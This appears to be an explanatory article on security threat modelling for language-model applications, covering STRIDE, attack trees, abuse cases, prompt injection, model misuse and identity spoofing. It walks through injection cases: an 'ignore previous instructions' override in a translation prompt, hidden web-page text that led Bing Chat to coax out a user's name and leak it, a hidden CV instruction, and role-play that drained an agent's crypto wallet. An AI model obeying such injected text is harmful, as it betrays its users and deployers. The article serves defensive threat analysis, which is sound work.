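# Prompt injection, model misuse and identity spoofing in security threat models

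## What is a threat model, and what changes when the system contains a language model?

A threat model is a structured account of what can go wrong in a system, who could cause it, and what the people responsible for the system will do about it. Software teams try to draw one up during design, when a flaw is easier to fix than it is after release. Microsoft developed much of the practice between about 1999 and 2012 for programs that follow fixed rules. Teams now also apply it to products built around large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to continue whatever text they receive. Prompt injection, model misuse and identity spoofing are three of the threats these products face, and the older method makes them easier to tell apart.

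### The four questions

Most threat modelling today follows four questions, which the consultant Adam Shostack (2024) explains in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. A team asks what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did a good job. An older version of the first question, "What are you building?", still appears in Packt's *How To Use This Book*. Shostack now words it as "What are we working on?" because "building" invites a team to revisit everything it has already built, and "you" makes security a job for outsiders.

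*Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, uses a fictional company called Fabrikam as an example. Its salespeople send accounting files from their laptops to a server, which analyses them and produces weekly reports. To describe what they are working on, Fabrikam's engineers would list the system's assets. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines an asset as anything of value in the system that needs protection, including intangible things such as customer trust. Fabrikam's assets include the sales files, the list of salespeople and the server's ability to finish its calculations every week.

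Then they draw the system. A data-flow diagram has a circle for each process (a running program), two parallel lines for each data store, a rectangle for each person or outside system, and arrows for the data that moves between them. Threat modellers add a dotted line, called a trust boundary, wherever data or requests pass between parts they trust to different degrees. At Fabrikam that line separates the laptops from the server. Hernan and colleagues first drew the programs on each laptop in detail, then replaced them with plain rectangles, because an attacker can send anything to the server without using Fabrikam's software. Requests that cross the line usually need authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorisation (checking what that person may do), and the server may have to validate the data that comes with them.

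### What can go wrong

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *threat actor* as "an individual or a group posing a threat". Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* points out that some security people say "threat" when they mean the actor, so it helps to write each threat out in full. Microsoft asks for the actor, any preconditions, what the actor does, and the consequences. For Fabrikam, one entry might read: a competitor with access to the network a salesperson is using reads the files in transit and learns who Fabrikam's customers are.

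Many teams find such entries using STRIDE, a checklist of six threat classes, each of which violates one property that a secure system should have. Shostack, who taught STRIDE to Microsoft's product teams, found that brainstorming went much better with some structure. The examples below follow his teaching chart.

| Threat | Property it violates | Ordinary example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: impersonating someone or something | Authentication: the system has established who its users are | A website passes itself off as microsoft.com |
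| Tampering: modifying data or code | Integrity: only the right people change data, in appropriate ways | Someone alters a packet as it crosses the office network |
| Repudiation: denying an action one took | Non-repudiation: users cannot act and later deny it | An employee sends an email and claims not to have sent it |
| Information disclosure: exposing data to people with no right to it | Confidentiality: only the intended people can see the data | Someone publishes a customer list on a website |
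| Denial of service: stopping or degrading a service | Availability: the system is ready when people need it | An attacker crashes a web server |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining capabilities without authorisation | Authorisation: the system explicitly allows or denies each user access | A user with a limited account gains an administrator's rights |

The team goes through the diagram one element at a time. It checks processes for all six classes of threat; data flows and data stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service; and the people and outside systems at the edge for spoofing and repudiation.

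The classes overlap. For example, if an attacker deletes a laptop from Fabrikam's list of sales systems, its owner can no longer register sales. Hernan and colleagues classify this as tampering, but acknowledge that it could also be classified as denial of service and advise readers not to worry too much about the terminology. The checklist also has gaps. Microsoft warns that it does not replace thinking like an attacker, and says teams should challenge assumptions such as the belief that every authenticated user has benign intent.

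An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and works backwards. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. The goal is the root, and the branches are ways to reach it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. An AND node needs all its branches. To overhear the combination, for instance, an attacker must both listen in and get the owner to say it aloud. Once each leaf has an estimated cost, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches.

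This lets a defender estimate how much a countermeasure would raise the cost of an attack. In Schneier's illustrative figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Suppose the owner pays that person more, which raises the necessary bribe to $80,000. The cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because threatening the person is now cheaper than bribing them. The tree also has to account for who the attacker is. Bored graduate students studying a system's security seldom use bribery or blackmail, but organised criminals may.

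Abuse cases address the same question through stories. Software designers had long written use cases, each describing one complete interaction with a system, such as withdrawing cash from a machine. McDermott and Fox, in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (1999), defined an abuse case as a complete interaction whose results harm the system, one of the actors or someone with a stake in the system. They don't count an outsider obtaining a session key (a secret that protects one connection) as an abuse case unless he then does harm with it, such as by posting it on a public website.

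McDermott and Fox use the example of an online laboratory for teaching security. They model a student who copies another's solution as a new actor, "Malicious Student", and describe that actor's resources, skills and objectives. The separate name distinguishes this role from that of an ordinary student, even when the same person fills both. They add that some customers are touchy about any discussion of insiders.

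### What to do about it, and whether it was enough

For each threat, the team can mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Eliminating a risk can be as simple as dropping a feature. In Shostack's example, a sign-up process collects pictures of identity documents that nobody uses again, and the simplest way to protect those pictures is to stop collecting them. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen defences are in place.

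The last question began as a mechanical check of whether a diagram existed, whether the team had found threats and filed them as work to do, and whether anyone had fixed them. Shostack now also asks people whether they would go through the exercise again. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which he wrote with fourteen other practitioners, softens the wording to "Did we do a good enough job?" He sees the appeal of this version for beginners but thinks it draws attention away from improvement over the long run.

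### How a language-model application works

Hernan and colleagues warn that threats often appear only when someone connects two systems, because the connection breaks assumptions that each system's designers made. Suppose Fabrikam adds a language-model assistant that answers managers' questions about sales and can read and send email for them.

Fabrikam first has to settle which parts of this are its own. *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, from the Shostack + Friends Blog, distinguishes between companies that train a model, companies that run a model someone else trained, and companies that call one over the internet. Fabrikam is in the third group, so it must also consider what each call discloses to the model's provider, the company that trains and serves the model. Fabrikam is the deployer, the company that builds the model into a product or workflow.

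When a manager types a question, ordinary code at Fabrikam combines it with other text before sending it to the model. Everything the model receives for one response makes up its context window. This includes the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and which users often cannot see, as IBM's *What is a context window?* notes. It also includes the conversation so far and documents that the application has retrieved because they seem relevant. Real Python's *context window* adds attached files, descriptions of the available tools and the results those tools have returned. All of it counts toward a maximum length in tokens (words or fragments of words), which for some current models runs into the millions.

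A language model on its own produces only text. A tool call turns that text into action. OpenAI's *Function calling* illustrates the sequence with a question about the weather in Paris:

1. The application sends the model the question and a description of a weather function.
2. The model returns a structured request to run that function for Paris.
3. The application's own code runs the function.
4. The application sends the result back to the model, together with the earlier text.
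5. The model produces a sentence for the user: 25 degrees in Paris today.

The model's output determines whether the system calls a function. In Microsoft's *Use the functions tool*, where the tool is a clock, "Hello" produces an ordinary greeting and "What time is it?" produces a function call.

If Fabrikam replaces the weather function with one that queries the sales database and another that sends email, and lets the model request several calls in a row, it has an agent. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. Engineering guidance from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how each step produces more text that may go into the next context window. A sentence from an email that the agent opened at step two can therefore still affect what it does at step nine.

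### What the model changes

Fabrikam's old server kept instructions separate from data. Programmers wrote the instructions, salespeople supplied the data, and the code treated a sales file as numbers to add up. The assistant's context window holds the developer's instructions and a stranger's email in one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, technical director David C writes that "under the hood of an LLM, there's no distinction made between 'data' or 'instructions'". He therefore doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection completely. His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model may do so.

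Because of this, the diagram needs another dotted line. Fabrikam can still draw one between the outside world and its mail store, but the text of an email later enters the same context window as the system prompt, and most engineers would not think to draw a line there. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* therefore treats the code that assembles the prompt as a security boundary, and counts the integrity of instructions and context among the assets.

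The same input can also produce different responses from run to run, so a tester learns little from a single failed attack. Microsoft advises teams to consider ranges of behaviour, including rare and severe failures, and notes that models perform unevenly across languages and dialects even when nobody means any harm. Developers can make some models' output repeatable by fixing the random seed. However, *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, notes that an attacker can then search for an input that works every time.

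The amount of damage an attacker can do depends mostly on the assistant's real credentials. When the model requests a database query, Fabrikam's code runs it under whatever account Fabrikam set up, and that account may have more access than the person asking. nccdavid describes a model that compares financial records and so can read several customers' data, although the ordinary interface shows each customer only his own. An attacker who can steer the model can get at the other customers' data too. He advises treating the model as a potential threat actor and withholding from it anything one would withhold from an attacker. This stretches NIST's definition, which covers people, but it works as a planning rule and doesn't require deciding whether a model has motives.

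### Prompt injection, misuse and spoofing

Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its developer's or user's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the application, and indirect when it arrives in content the system reads, such as the CV.

Model misuse means using a model's capabilities or access for a purpose that its provider or deployer forbids. Someone who has a chatbot write phishing emails to steal passwords is misusing it, whether or not they had to trick the chatbot into writing them.

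Identity spoofing is pretending to be another user, service, agent or message source to gain the trust or rights attached to that identity. It works when authentication is missing or weak, or when the impostor has stolen the required credentials.

Prompt injection is a technique, misuse is a purpose or outcome, and spoofing is a failure of authentication, so one attack can be all three. Suppose a competitor emails Fabrikam's assistant from an address forged to look like the sales director's. The message contains text that makes the model look up the customer list and send it to an outside account. The forged address is spoofing, the text is an indirect prompt injection, and the export is misuse because Fabrikam gave the assistant database access for its managers' work.

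These threats can also occur separately. The candidate with the doctored CV applied under his own name, so he injected a prompt without spoofing anyone's identity. A Fabrikam manager who is about to join the competitor could sign in as herself and ask the assistant for the customer list. That is misuse without injection or spoofing, and even a perfect identity check would not stop it.

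## What kind of security flaw is prompt injection?

Security teams classify a flaw by its cause, because the cause determines which fix will work. They disagree about the cause of prompt injection. Some group it with SQL injection, an attack on databases that programmers can reliably prevent. Others call the model a confused deputy, meaning a program that has its own privileges and lets an outsider direct their use. If the second group is right, developers may be able to limit the damage but not eliminate the flaw.

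### From a translation prompt to poisoned web pages

The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted some experiments with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) uses Goodside's example of a translation program. The program's developer writes a fixed instruction to translate the following text from English to French, and the program adds whatever the user types to the end. Goodside typed a sentence telling the model to ignore those directions and give the translation as "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 did so. He then expanded the developer's instruction with a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model, and that it must not follow them, but the output didn't change.

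This is direct injection, and in 2022 it mostly caused embarrassment. Willison got GPT-3 to print the developer's prompt. A few days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and users soon got it to promise to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

In each of these cases the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) examines attacks by someone other than the user. The researchers tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. They hid instructions in a part of a web page that browsers don't display. One set told the model to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. In a test session, a researcher playing the user asked about the weather. The chatbot answered, asked about his plans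 for the next day, learned that he was a journalist, and asked whether he wrote under his real name. After he gave his name, it urged him to follow a link that contained a scrambled copy of it, which would have sent the name to whoever ran the site. The injected text had not mentioned the weather, journalism or any method of persuasion.

The user had become the victim, and the attacker needed no access to the chatbot. Greshake and colleagues also built mock applications with email and memory, in which injected text copied itself into outgoing messages or reappeared in a later session. These demonstrations used prepared content, so they show that the attacks are possible but not how often they succeed. Some of the attacks were fragile. For example, instructions hidden in code comments could steer GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, but were much less effective in larger projects.

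The doctored CV in the National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) example works the same way. The candidate can put his hidden line in the same colour as the page, so a recruiter who opens the file sees nothing odd. But the application extracts the text without its colours and pastes it after the recruiter's instruction to score the CV. The model receives a single text in which the candidate's command comes last, and it may well approve him. The software then records the approval as the result of an ordinary assessment.

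### Injection and jailbreaking

A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its provider trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a bomb, whereas a prompt injection displaces the task that a developer or user set. Goodside didn't need a jailbreak to get "Haha pwned!!" because no provider trains a model to refuse to write that, and the candidate with the doctored CV doesn't need one either. People often use the two terms interchangeably, and the early literature encouraged this. Greshake and colleagues, for example, counted getting round a model's content restrictions as a kind of prompt injection.

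Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, treat prompt injection and jailbreaking as successive steps. In their account, injection is complete once the attacker's text is in the context window, and jailbreaking follows if something would otherwise stop the model from acting on that text. Each can also make the other more effective. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak but didn't block similar text that arrived in a web page.

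The distinction matters for defence because safety training focuses on harmful requests, and an injected request may not look harmful. Emailing a customer list, for example, is a normal office task, and whether it is an attack depends on who asked for it.

### The case for code injection

SQL is a language for querying databases. In Willison's illustration, a website looks up a user by joining a fixed piece of SQL to whatever name the visitor enters. An attacker enters `'; drop table users;` as his name. The quotation mark closes the name early, and the database runs the rest as a second command, which deletes the table of users. A program that joins a developer's fixed instruction to a stranger's text and sends the result to a language model is the same kind of program.

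MITRE, a US non-profit, follows this reasoning in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the main public catalogue of software weaknesses. The CWE gives each type of weakness a number so that vulnerability reports can refer to it. The CWE Program first added prompt injection as an example under command injection (CWE-77), the general class in which outside input alters a command. In November 2024 it gave prompt injection its own entry beneath that class, *CWE-1427*. The entry covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives.

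MITRE illustrates the weakness with a tool that explains the difference between two CWE numbers. An attacker enters a number followed by a request for a pirate poem, and the tool writes one. The remedy is to reject any input that isn't "CWE-" followed by digits. This works because a legitimate input can only take one form, whereas CVs and emails have no fixed pattern to check against.

The entry's other advice is harder to defend. MITRE rates cleaning up the input as highly effective, but David C of the NCSC warns against relying on filters for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. In a second example, a joke-telling agent has a secret token in its system prompt. MITRE adds a sentence telling the model to refuse requests for the token and describes the risk as "significantly mitigated". Goodside tried a sterner warning in 2022 and it failed, though on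 a weaker model. MITRE also suggests the sounder fix of keeping secrets out of the prompt.

MITRE also cautions that a different entry might suit cases where the core problem is a jailbreak, or a third-party source that the developer should not have trusted, as can happen with indirect injection. MITRE's entry for prompt injection therefore fits Goodside's version better than Greshake's. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists only 19 vulnerabilities under that entry's number. In one, from August 2026, an injected prompt could bypass the step where a set of Amazon agent tools asks for consent before running system commands. The count is a poor guide to how common the problem is, because analysts may have filed other cases elsewhere.

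### The case for a confused deputy

The alternative classification comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler permission to write to the compiler's own directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Customers who used the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records with the debugging output.

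Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse to write in other directories, because customers have good reasons to want that. It can't refuse to write in its own directory either, since someone with proper access might ask for a file there. A list of forbidden files would need updating every time someone added a sensitive one. He concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and no way to specify which it was using for a given action.

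His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for his output file. The customer could not have supplied one for the billing file because he held none.

MITRE also lists this weakness, as *CWE-441*, in which a product passes on a request without preserving where it came from, so that the product itself appears to be the source. In the Fabrikam example, a stranger's email leads the assistant to query the sales database. The query arrives under the assistant's account, with nothing to connect it to the stranger.

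MITRE adds that the confused deputy is arguably a fundamental part of most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker, including SQL injection. A vulnerable program already has the right to run commands or open files, and the attacker gets it to run or open the wrong ones. The two classifications are therefore largely compatible, because "code injection" describes how the attacker's text comes to act as an instruction, and "confused deputy" describes why that gives him anything he didn't already have. A chatbot without tools or private data, like Goodside's translator, has very little authority for an attacker to misuse, while an agent with a mailbox and a database has plenty. This is probably why the deputy comparison became more popular as agents did.

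MITRE hasn't linked CWE-1427 to CWE-441. Its *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a selection published in April 2026, includes CWE-1427 but not CWE-441. It does include running with unnecessary privileges, under the alternative name "Excessive Agency", which partly overlaps with CWE-441.

### The NCSC's argument

David C's December 2025 post starts with the fix for SQL injection. In SQL, an instruction is something the database engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query. A parameterised query keeps them apart by sending the command with a placeholder and supplying the user's text separately. The engine can never execute that text, whatever it contains. This removes the cause of the flaw, so programmers do not have to anticipate each attack.

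A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, which includes both the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV. David C therefore regards detection tools, special training and markers around data as attempts to add this separation to a technology that lacks it, so he doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries fix SQL injection.

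He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The word "inherently" matters because Hardy's remedy, capabilities, would not stop the model from being confused. The compiler's code already specified which file was for statistics and which was for the customer, so it only needed a way to express that, which capabilities provided. A model given a separate capability for each job would still choose between them based on the text in its context window, some of which the attacker wrote.

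Designers should therefore manage the flaw as a risk. David C tells them to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and to constrain those tools with ordinary code. He likes the rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

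The history since 2022 supports his view. Willison's first idea was a model that would accept instructions and data as separate inputs, much like a parameterised query. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already did this, and that injection through the data input still worked. Four days after naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he thought the separate-inputs solution would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the current design of language models.

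The lack of a built-in separation between instructions and data does not prove that models can't learn one. Nothing in a model's design separates French from English either, yet models learn to keep them apart, and they could in principle learn to separate instructions from data equally well. But a security boundary has to hold against attackers who search for exceptions, and a learned separation that works 99 times in 100 leaves exceptions for them to find. This supports David C's actual wording, that the flaw *may* never go away.

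MITRE's AI selection raises a different objection, that the distinction between control and data is less deep than AI researchers think, because CWE describes weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether code, configuration or a trained model produces it. That approach is reasonable for a catalogue, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to know whether a parameterised query is available.

David C also draws a warning from the history of SQL injection, a flaw that has a complete fix. Attackers have known about it since the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after companies had built SQL into much of the web without protecting it.

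### Three replies

One reply is that developers can train models to rank their sources, so that the system prompt outweighs the user and the user outweighs a retrieved document. But the model has to recognise where each piece of text came from, and the labels that mark this are in the same context window as the text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, note that untrusted text can therefore imitate trusted text (forging a role this way is a form of spoofing). Their survey includes automated attacks that get past such rankings. This training may make successful attacks rarer, but it doesn't provide a parameterised query's guarantee that input is treated only as data.

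Another approach is to mark which text is data. On the day Willison published his post, Goodside proposed putting the text to be translated inside quotation marks in a strict data format. Brian Mastenbrook soon got around this with text that imitated the end of one translation and the start of the next. Newer methods work better. David C cites Microsoft research that found marking data sections makes injection harder, but he doesn't claim it makes injection impossible.

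A stronger version moves the separation between instructions and data out of the model. Ordinary code decides which actions the agent can take, and text in a document can't add new ones. David C cites work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this kind of design. Advocates of the design accept his premise, since they stop relying on the model to make that separation.

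Designs that keep outside text from controlling an agent also face a problem that doesn't arise in SQL, which Wang and colleagues call the context-dependent task. A user might ask a coding agent to set up a project by following its configuration file, or tell an assistant to do one thing if an email contains a certain answer and something else if it doesn't. In both cases the user wants outside text to determine what the agent does. If the design blocks that text, the agent can't do the job, and if it allows the text, an attacker who controls it has a chance to redirect the agent. This problem would remain even if models separated instructions from data perfectly, because the user has asked for the data to act as an instruction.

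The third reply is that prompt injection resembles social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access. A short commentary on Willison's posts, also called *Prompt Injection Attacks Against GPT-3*, compared language models to call-centre staff, whom companies train not to give out a customer's address. Like the models, these staff receive instructions and information through the same channel, and no amount of training makes them immune to manipulation. Some attacks do look like confidence tricks. Brodt and colleagues describe how, in November 2024, role-playing as an administrator helped extract $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by an AI agent called Freysa.

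People who hold this view accept David C's main point, that the flaw won't disappear, and add that organisations already live with a similar one by limiting what a single clerk can do. That is sound advice for agents too. The comparison fails in two ways. Some of the attacks in Wang and colleagues' survey are strings of characters that mean nothing to a human reader, so they wouldn't fool a clerk. Also, a con artist has to deceive each clerk separately, while a single poisoned web page can affect every user whose assistant reads it.

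### Injection as the first step of a longer attack

Brodt and colleagues, including Bruce Schneier, known for his work on attack trees, think the argument over comparing prompt injection to SQL injection has kept attention on the point where a malicious prompt enters a system. They propose the word *promptware* for prompts that behave like malware, and they divide an attack into seven stages, modelled on the "kill chain" that defenders use to analyse intrusions into ordinary networks.

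| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context window | Google Assistant reads a calendar invitation |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets past refusals or standing instructions | Role-play overcomes a model's training |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model report which files and tools it can reach | A 2024 demonstration probes its host application |
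| Persistence | The text survives in stored documents or in the assistant's memory | A web page plants instructions in ChatGPT's memory |
| Command and control | The application fetches new instructions from the attacker | ChatGPT repeatedly checks a page on GitHub for commands |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other users or applications | A prompt called Morris II copies itself into outgoing emails |
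| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what he wanted | GitHub Copilot runs the attacker's code |

An attack can skip stages, though command and control requires persistence. Reconnaissance comes later than in a conventional intrusion, where the attacker studies the target first. A poisoned web page may reach an application that the page's author has never heard of, and the injected prompt then has the model describe its surroundings.

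The paper applies the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The three from 2023 involved two or three stages each, and several later ones reached five. The abstract reports at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, while the introduction reports at least 15. The paper's case-by-case table supports the higher figure.

The stage counts need some caution. Brodt and colleagues define privilege escalation broadly enough to find it in 33 of the 36 cases. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the only privilege escalation they record is that the assistant automatically mixed retrieved content into its context. Without that stage, many of the four-stage attacks would have three. Brodt and colleagues also selected prominent cases, most of them researchers' demonstrations, so the trend partly reflects what researchers chose to build and publish.

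Their comparison with SQL injection also slightly overstates the contrast. They describe SQL injection as confined to the database and prompt injection as reaching everything the application can reach, but David C notes that SQL injection can sometimes let an attacker run code on the database server. Neither objection changes the practical point that, even if nobody can reliably keep injected instructions out, a defender can still stop them from being saved to memory, block the fetching of new ones, or prevent an email assistant from sending mail unsupervised.

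### How the assumed attacker has changed

Wang and colleagues collected 78 papers on prompt injection, up to October 2025, leaving out papers on jailbreaking. Of the 78, 37 are about attacks. In 17 of these the attacker types the prompt himself, and in 20 he plants it in something the system will read. In only nine of the 37 can the attacker inspect the model's internal workings, which is called "white-box" access. In the other 28 he sees only the model's output, or less.

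Those totals cover the whole period, but Wang and colleagues also describe how the research changed. Earlier work tended to attack a bare model, often with access to its internals, while more recent work attacks applications and agents from outside. The aims have also shifted from getting a model to produce forbidden text to making a system take the wrong action. The attacker tries to corrupt what the system does in 30 of the 37 papers, to steal data in four, and to disable the service in two. In 27 of the papers, the attacker hides the text, for example by burying it in a long document or encoding it so that a human reader won't notice it.

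The skill that attacks require still varies a great deal. Researchers wrote the malicious text by hand in 16 papers, much as Goodside did, and in 14 they used software to search for wording that works, sometimes trying thousands of variations. Wang and colleagues complain that people who test defences still rely mainly on handwritten attacks, so a good test result may not show how well a defence would work against an attacker who uses search software.

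## What counts as model misuse, and who is the attacker?

Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot to write phishing emails, whereas searching by computer for wording that hijacks a model takes some skill. Security teams call the phishing request misuse, but they also use the word for stolen access, agents steered by an outsider, and honest mistakes. The person responsible differs in each case, and so does the company best placed to intervene.

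### Four meanings of one word

| What happens | Who does it | Who suffers | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user turns the model on other people | A customer or employee with a valid account | People outside the system | The provider, and the deployer where it knows its users |
| Someone steals or exhausts access to the model | A thief with a stolen key, or a customer who copies the model | The deployer who pays the bill, or the provider | The deployer protects its keys; the provider watches for unusual use |
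| An outsider steers an agent into misusing its tools | The author of an email or web page | The deployer and its users | Mainly the deployer, who chose the tools |
| A user misuses the system by accident | Someone who means no harm | That user, or anyone who relies on the result | Mainly the deployer, through design |

A provider can only restrict people who use its own model. As the Shostack + Friends Blog points out, an attacker who uses someone else's model has to get past its safety tools, while one who trains their own mostly needs a collection of successful attacks as training data.

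Stolen access is closest to ordinary crime. If a programmer at Fabrikam leaves the key to the company's model account in public code, a stranger can run his own requests at Fabrikam's expense, or use up its allowance so that managers' questions go unanswered. A paying customer can steal from the provider by collecting a model's answers in bulk and training a cheaper model on them, which is called distillation. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic now prevents some Claude Opus 5.5 users from editing earlier text in the model's context, which the company says makes large-scale copying harder. The restriction covers only developer accounts created since 31 August 2026.

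When an outsider steers an agent, the misuse is what the agent does with its tools, and the user may not have broken any rule, so this is again a confused deputy problem. If a stranger's email leads Fabrikam's assistant to export the customer list, suspending the manager who was using it would not help.

Microsoft describes three patterns of accidental misuse. In the first, users overestimate the system's intelligence, as when a manager treats a sales forecast as an expert's judgement. In the second, they use its output in ways nobody intended, or assume safeguards that don't exist. In the third, they rely on it too much and accept wrong answers, typically because the design makes errors hard to spot. A Fabrikam manager who sees a total without the figures behind it is unlikely to notice if it is wrong. Calling this misuse stretches the word, since nobody forbade her to ask for a total. Microsoft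 includes it because these failures cause real harm even without an adversary.

### Where STRIDE falls short

STRIDE works well for a stolen key (spoofing) and an exhausted allowance (denial of service). It can also describe a steered agent, whose actions usually amount to information disclosure or elevation of privilege. It is poorly suited to describing a user who uses the model to harm other people, because all six security properties behind STRIDE can still hold. The user has signed in as himself, he has permission for his actions, and the data stays intact.

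An access check works on accounts and data, so it can't establish why a manager who may read a customer's record wants to read it. The check would therefore treat the user as authorised, even if a team argued that he isn't because Fabrikam's rules forbid fraud.

The victim is also hard to place in the threat model. The person who receives a phishing email may not appear on the team's diagram. If she does, the team checks her only for spoofing and repudiation, and neither check covers harm the system could do to her.

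Microsoft suggests asking who the adversary is, what they are trying to achieve, and how the system could help them, whether or not its makers intended it to. The last question also covers adversaries who don't break in. Abuse cases, which McDermott and Fox proposed in 1999, are a practical way to answer it. Each one tells the story of a harmful interaction. Here is one for Fabrikam.

**Abuse case: a manager diverts a customer's payment**

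The actor is a dishonest manager who has a valid account and permission to see sales in his own region. He has ordinary office skills and can't program. He wants to have a customer's payment for a large bill sent to his own bank account.

*Starting point.* A customer owes Fabrikam $60,000, due this month.

*Interaction.*

1. He signs in and asks the assistant which customers in his region owe the most. It queries the database and lists them, as it would for any manager.
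2. He asks for recent emails to the customer at the top of the list. The assistant shows him messages he already has the right to read.
3. He asks for a polite letter, in the style of those emails, to say that Fabrikam has changed banks. The assistant writes it.
4. He copies the letter into a private email account, adds his own account number and sends it to the customer.
5. The customer pays him.

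*Harm.* The customer loses $60,000 and may still owe Fabrikam the same amount. Fabrikam may lose the customer.

The first three steps violate none of STRIDE's properties. The fourth is spoofing, because the manager poses as Fabrikam's accounts department, but it happens in a private mailbox that Fabrikam's diagram doesn't include.

Writing the story out shows who could stop the attack. The model's provider sees a request for a routine business letter and has no good reason to refuse. Fabrikam knows that its sales managers never announce a change of bank, so it can have the assistant send any such request to the finance department. It can also tell customers to confirm new bank details by telephone, which would work just as well against a manager who wrote the letter without the assistant.

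Fabrikam's team can write a useful set of abuse cases in an afternoon because its assistant does only a few jobs. But a provider that sells a general-purpose model can't write abuse cases for every customer, and it may know nothing about their businesses.

### Actor, capability and added harm

For the worst outcomes, providers instead choose a few kinds of catastrophe and assess whether each new model would give someone the ability to cause one. They use the answer to help decide what safeguards the model needs.

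Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team trying to develop a novel weapon could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

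Both definitions specify an actor, a capability and the difference the model makes. They need the third element because a model that repeats a textbook adds little for someone who could read it. Anthropic had experts develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, so the result depends a good deal on who is judging.

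Another exercise suggests that Mythos 5.1 may not be far below CB-2. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, planned a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of the plant-disease specialists from those of the general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. However, the trial was small, and the general microbiologists were not amateurs. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 because it produces few new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that only an expert is likely to catch.

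Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, also treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic had said of Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to know with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and that it prefers to assume so. The resulting protections include classifiers (programs that screen conversations as they happen), controls on who may have an exemption, rewards for people who report ways round the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. Opus 5.5 also has the expanded restrictions on biology that Anthropic introduced for earlier models below CB-2, so a model can get extra safeguards before it crosses the next threshold.

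By contrast, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes a model as "Critical" for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Neither condition mentions the attacker's education or resources, presumably because a model at this level would supply most of the skill.

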